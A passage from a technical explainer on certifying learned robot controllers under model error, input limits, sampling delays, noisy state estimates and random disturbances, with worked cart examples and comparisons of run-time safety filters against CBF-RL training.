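The real system then satisfies h' ≥ -ah. Adding the margin Lε is the same as applying the ordinary condition to h - Lε/a, so designers can also think of it as shrinking the safe set. For the cart with gains of 1, putting the wall at 0.87 in the filter's inequality is enough.

Some sets already have a margin for error. On the edge of the ellipse V ≤ 1.25, the learned controller makes V fall at a rate of at least 0.69, and the ellipse stays invariant for errors up to 0.22. The unit disc has no such margin, because of the state (1, 0).

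Tightening the CLF condition in the same way does not always restore convergence to the target. On the line x1 = -2x2, the input has no effect on V, and the drift lowers V at a rate of 5x2². An error of 0.05 can raise V at a rate of 0.25|x2|, which exceeds the drift's effect when |x2| is below 0.05. No input can therefore guarantee that V decreases at points on this line within 0.11 of the target.

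A robust certificate satisfies its inequalities for every disturbance in a given set. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a discrete-time system has a robust k-inductive barrier certificate if and only if it is robustly safe, so requiring such a certificate excludes no robustly safe discrete-time system. But someone must first specify the disturbances. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size.

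### Certificates trained for perturbed dynamics

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, extend the discrete-time reach-while-avoid conditions to a next state that may be off by up to δ. Only the decrease condition changes. For every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, they require

V(x) - V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of f(x, π(x)).

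The earlier proof of safety and arrival then holds whatever the perturbation.

An ordinary certificate is already robust to small perturbations. If V falls by at least ε at each step of the model and has Lipschitz constant L, perturbing the next state by δ raises V there by at most Lδ, so V still falls whenever δ is below ε/L. Multiplying V by a constant leaves ε/L unchanged, so robust training has to increase ε relative to L.

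In the earlier certificate for the cart sampled every 0.1 time units, ε is 0.0025 and the steepest slope of V is about 2.95, so the rule allows perturbations of up to 0.0008 per step. This limit is conservative because V is steep only far from the target, where it also decreases by much more than 0.0025 per step. Comparing the decrease with the slope at each state raises the limit to about 0.004.

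Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for robustness. The first searches for the perturbation that raises V most and penalises V at the resulting state. The search may miss the worst case, so a loss of zero does not prove robustness even at the training states. The second subtracts Lδ from the observed decrease, which is conservative but covers every perturbation at those states. The third penalises the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. This product bounds L everywhere, so combining it with an ordinary certificate that a verifier has checked gives a guarantee for the whole region.

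They tested these methods on a pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task. The largest certified perturbation was up to 4.6 times as large as the baseline's, and the success rate under strong perturbations was up to 2.4 times as high. Dawson and colleagues had already trained a CLBF for uncertain models in 2021.

### When the model comes from data

Sometimes engineers have measurements of a system but no reliable equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the true equations have the form

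x' = AZ(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum, the list might contain the angle, its sine, the speed and the torque. With enough varied samples of x, u and x', A follows from linear algebra.

If the measurements of x' contain errors, so does the estimate of A. Let the columns of a matrix D hold the errors in the samples, and suppose that DDᵀ is at most ΔΔᵀ for a known matrix Δ. The estimated velocity at a state is a weighted sum of the measured velocities, with weights w(x) that the method can compute. The true V' therefore differs from the estimated one by ∇V · Dw. For any s > 0, this difference is at most

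½(s|Δᵀ∇V|² + |w|²/s).

If the estimated V' plus this expression is negative at every state other than the target, V falls for every system consistent with the data. Training adjusts s along with the controller and V. The best s varies from state to state, but the method uses one value for all of them, which makes the condition stricter than necessary.

Hu and colleagues applied this to balancing a pendulum upright, using 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each component of x'. The checked region included angles up to 3.14 radians and speeds up to 2. dReal proved the robust condition everywhere in this region outside a ball of radius 0.05 in rescaled coordinates. They covered the ball with a local analysis, but estimated its bounds on second derivatives from dense samples, so this last step is not a full proof.

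The system converges to the target itself despite the uncertain model, because every function in the list is zero at the upright position and so the model error vanishes there. The guarantee would not cover a type of friction missing from the list, or gusts of wind during operation, because the method accounts only for errors in the data used for identification.

More data does not necessarily help, because the assumed bound on the combined error grows with the number of samples. Hu and colleagues report that this growth makes the condition harder to satisfy, although they still certified a controller with 1,000 samples. Wang and colleagues describe their study as the first to synthesise neural certificates that provably satisfy a robust decrease condition. That claim seems too broad, since Hu and colleagues cite a 2022 method that verified neural Lyapunov functions for unknown systems using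 bounds on the model error.

### Motors with limited strength

A certificate that assumes unlimited inputs may rely on forces that the motor cannot deliver. Inside the ellipse V ≤ 1.25, the cart's learned controller uses inputs of up to 1.22. If the motor can deliver only 1, it clips the input, and where x1 + x2 > 1 the rate of change becomes

V' = -(x1² + x2²) + (x1 + 2x2)(x1 + x2 - 1).

This is still negative throughout that part of the ellipse, and the opposite side follows by symmetry, so the certificate survives clipping.

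The filter for the wall can demand more braking than the cart has. At (-3, 4) it requires an input of -4, but full braking is only 1. With full braking, the cart needs a distance of 8 to stop and has 4, so it hits the wall at a velocity of about 2.8. The set that the filter was meant to keep invariant therefore contains states from which no available input can prevent a collision.

The remedy is a smaller safe set based on the braking distance:

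h = 1 - x1 - max(0, x2)²/2.

When the cart moves towards the wall, h' = -x2(1 + u), and full braking keeps h constant. When it moves away, h rises whatever the input. This h is therefore a CBF for a motor limited to 1. At the edge of the set, however, the cart needs all its braking power, which leaves none to correct for other errors. If the brake may deliver as little as 0.9, the term x2²/2 must become x2²/1.8.

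For neural controllers, designers can build the limit into the network. Hu and colleagues pass the output through the function tanh, which always lies between -1 and 1, and multiply the result by the motor's limit. The verifier then checks the controller with the limit included. They used this method to certify a controller that levitates an iron ball with a magnet while keeping the voltage within 2 units of its steady value.

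### The time between updates

A digital controller measures the state, computes an input and holds it until the next update. The inequality may hold at one measurement and fail before the next. With an interval of T between updates, the braked cart converges only if T is less than 2. With longer intervals, corrections come so late that the oscillations grow, even though V proves convergence from every state when the input changes continuously.

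For the barrier condition, suppose the designer can set the cart's velocity directly, so that x1' = u and h = 1 - x1. The largest input that satisfies h' ≥ -ah is u = ah. Holding this input constant for a time T changes h to (1 - aT)h, so the cart passes the wall exactly when aT > 1.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, generalise this calculation to curved safe sets. For x' = u and suitable step sizes, they prove that after k updates

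h ≥ (1 - aT)^k h(0) - μ(T)/(aT).

Here μ(T) bounds the error from treating h as linear over one step, and μ(T)/T goes to zero as T does. For the unit disc, with a speed of at most 1, a = 1 and T = 0.01, the last term is 0.01, so the state can be at most 0.005 outside the disc. The theorem covers only the update times, but a designer can add a margin to the inequality to cover the time between them. If the state moves at a speed of at most M, and the difference between the two sides of the inequality changes by at most K per unit of distance when the input is fixed, a margin of KMT at each update is enough.

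### Imperfect state estimates

A controller acts on an estimate x̂ of the state. The cart's controller applies -x̂1 - x̂2, which differs from the intended input by at most √2 e if the estimate is within e of the true state. Input-to-state stability covers this error like any other. With e = 0.05, V falls wherever |x| exceeds 0.16, and the cart converges to a ball of radius 0.26.

A safety filter also evaluates the barrier inequality at the estimate x̂ instead of the true state x. The filter for the wall requires u ≤ 1 - x1 - 2x2, and using x̂ can make the right-hand side too large by up to √5 e. Subtracting this amount from the right-hand side, 0.11 when e = 0.05, ensures that the inequality holds for every true state consistent with the estimate.

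The guarantee then depends on e. A sensor with a known tolerance may give a firm value for e, but for a neural network that estimates positions from camera images, the value usually comes from test images. The safety guarantee is then statistical, even if the verifier has proved everything else.

### Random disturbances

Worst-case margins require a bounded disturbance. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no margin covers every possible value. A certificate can still limit the probability of failure if its inequality holds on average.

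A nonnegative function B is a supermartingale along the system's random motion if, at every state x,

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x),

where E is the expected value over the next state x⁺. Suppose B is at most η at the starting states and at least 1 at the unsafe ones. The system then ever reaches an unsafe state with probability at most η. To see this, stop each run when it becomes unsafe. The expected value of B at that point is at least the probability of having stopped, and it cannot exceed the starting value.

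The corresponding condition for stability is that V falls by at least ε per step on average from every state outside a goal set. The system then reaches the goal set with probability 1, and from a state x it takes at most V(x)/ε steps on average.

As an example, sample the braked cart every 0.1 time units and add independent noise with standard deviation 0.03 to both position and velocity at each step. The noise raises the expected value of V by 2.5 × 0.03² = 0.00225, while the controller lowers V by at least 5 per cent. Outside the goal V ≤ 0.05, V therefore falls on average by at least 0.00025 per step. V is at least 1.25 at or beyond the wall. From rest at 0.289, where V = 0.125, the probability of hitting the wall before reaching the goal is at most

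0.125/1.25 = 10 per cent.

The true probability is far smaller. The bound uses only the average of V, and a function that rises more steeply towards the wall could give a tighter one.

Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee combined both properties in a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p, this is a nonnegative function V with three properties:

- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
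- V ≥ 1/(1 - p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at every state outside the goal where V ≤ 1/(1 - p).

The system then has a probability of at least p of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state. Multiplying the cart's V by 8 gives such a function for p = 0.9 if the cart starts where V ≤ 0.125. They represented V as a neural network, trained it together with the controller, and applied the method to three nonlinear reinforcement learning tasks. Wang and colleagues note that such guarantees are probabilistic, whereas their own are deterministic but require bounded perturbations.

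A guarantee that ends when the cart arrives avoids the problem of noise that never stops. If the cart must stay short of the wall while normally distributed noise continues forever, it will eventually hit the wall with probability 1, so only a guarantee for a limited time is possible. For a cart that starts at the target, the simplest bound on the probability of a collision within N steps is 0.00225N/1.25, which exceeds 1 after about 555 steps.

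### Keeping the filter or training without it

A safety filter corrects a learned policy's actions at run time, but it needs a state estimate, a model and a valid input at every step. Yang and colleagues aim to train policies that no longer need a filter. During training, a CBF filter corrects each action that the policy proposes. The reward also penalises proposals that violate the barrier inequality or differ from the corrected action, so the policy can learn to propose safe actions itself.

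The table compares four ways of training a policy to steer a point past obstacles in a two-dimensional simulation. It shows how often the policies from each method reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Used in training | Success with a run-time filter | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
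| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. The filter had corrected its unsafe proposals during training, and the reward did not discourage them. Adding the safety reward removed most of this problem, but turning off the run-time filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

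Without a run-time filter, training with both measures was only 0.8 percentage points better than training with the reward alone, a gap that could be chance in a test of this size. The advantage was clearer with random disturbances added to the motion, where the success rate was 91.7 per cent with both measures and 87.6 per cent with the reward alone.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the CBF terms stumbled. Yang and colleagues reported no success rates for these demonstrations. The theorem about discrete updates does not cover the robot, because it applies only to a point whose velocity the controller sets directly.

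Some researchers argue that noisy state estimates make run-time filters hard to use on real robots, and that a trained policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations. But the policy relies on the same sensors, so removing the filter leaves the estimation error in place and replaces an explicit safety margin with whatever margin the policy has learned to keep.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini keep their filter at run time, where it enforces V' ≤ -αV for a learned Lyapunov function V. They tighten this inequality to allow for error in their learned model of the robot arm. If the model's velocity is wrong by at most δ and the gradient of V has norm at most L, requiring V' ≤ -αV - Lδ in the model ensures V' ≤ -αV on the real arm. They report that tracking error on a simulated two-joint arm fell by 41 per cent with ordinary friction and 24 per cent with stronger friction.

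The margin can be large. Their estimate of L is about 600, so even a model error of 0.01 adds 6 to the rate at which V must decrease. They acknowledge that they estimate both L and δ empirically, and that training controls the average model error while the theorem depends on the maximum. At the target, V and its gradient are both zero, so no input can make V' negative and the tightened inequality has no solution for any δ > 0. The filter can therefore guarantee at most that the arm converges to a region around the target, as in the cart example.

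With the filter in place, the CBF or Lyapunov inequality holds for any policy, including one that has learned badly, as long as a valid input exists and the margins cover the errors. Without the filter, that proof no longer applies, and the remaining evidence is a success rate in tests. A verifier can still provide a proof by showing that the policy's own output satisfies the inequality at every state. This is feasible for small systems, but Yang and colleagues do not attempt it for the humanoid.

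### When the safe set itself is wrong

All these guarantees concern the set h ≥ 0, which a person chose, so even a correct proof may be of little use if h misdescribes the danger. On stairs, the barrier function in *CBF-RL* measures only the horizontal distance between the robot's foot and the next riser. A robot could keep h ≥ 0 at every moment and still fall over. In the obstacle course, the robot located obstacles with a camera and treated them as cylinders, so an obstacle that the camera missed had no barrier function.

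Adding a margin addresses part of this objection. If the cart's wall may be as close as 0.9, lowering the certified level of V from 1.25 to 1.01 keeps the cart short of the wall. Moving hazards require a further change, because h then depends on time as well as on the state. If the wall approaches at a speed of 0.2, h' is 0.2 lower than the value calculated from the cart's equations alone, and the controller has to compensate.

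An explicit h also makes mistakes easier to find. Engineers can inspect it and test it against recorded accidents without running the controller, which is much harder when safety is described only by the weights of a trained policy. Neither a margin nor a better proof protects against a hazard that h omits. Yang and colleagues propose future work on deriving barriers automatically and from perception. Designers would then have fewer hazards to list by hand, but the guarantee would depend on the data and sensors used to derive h.
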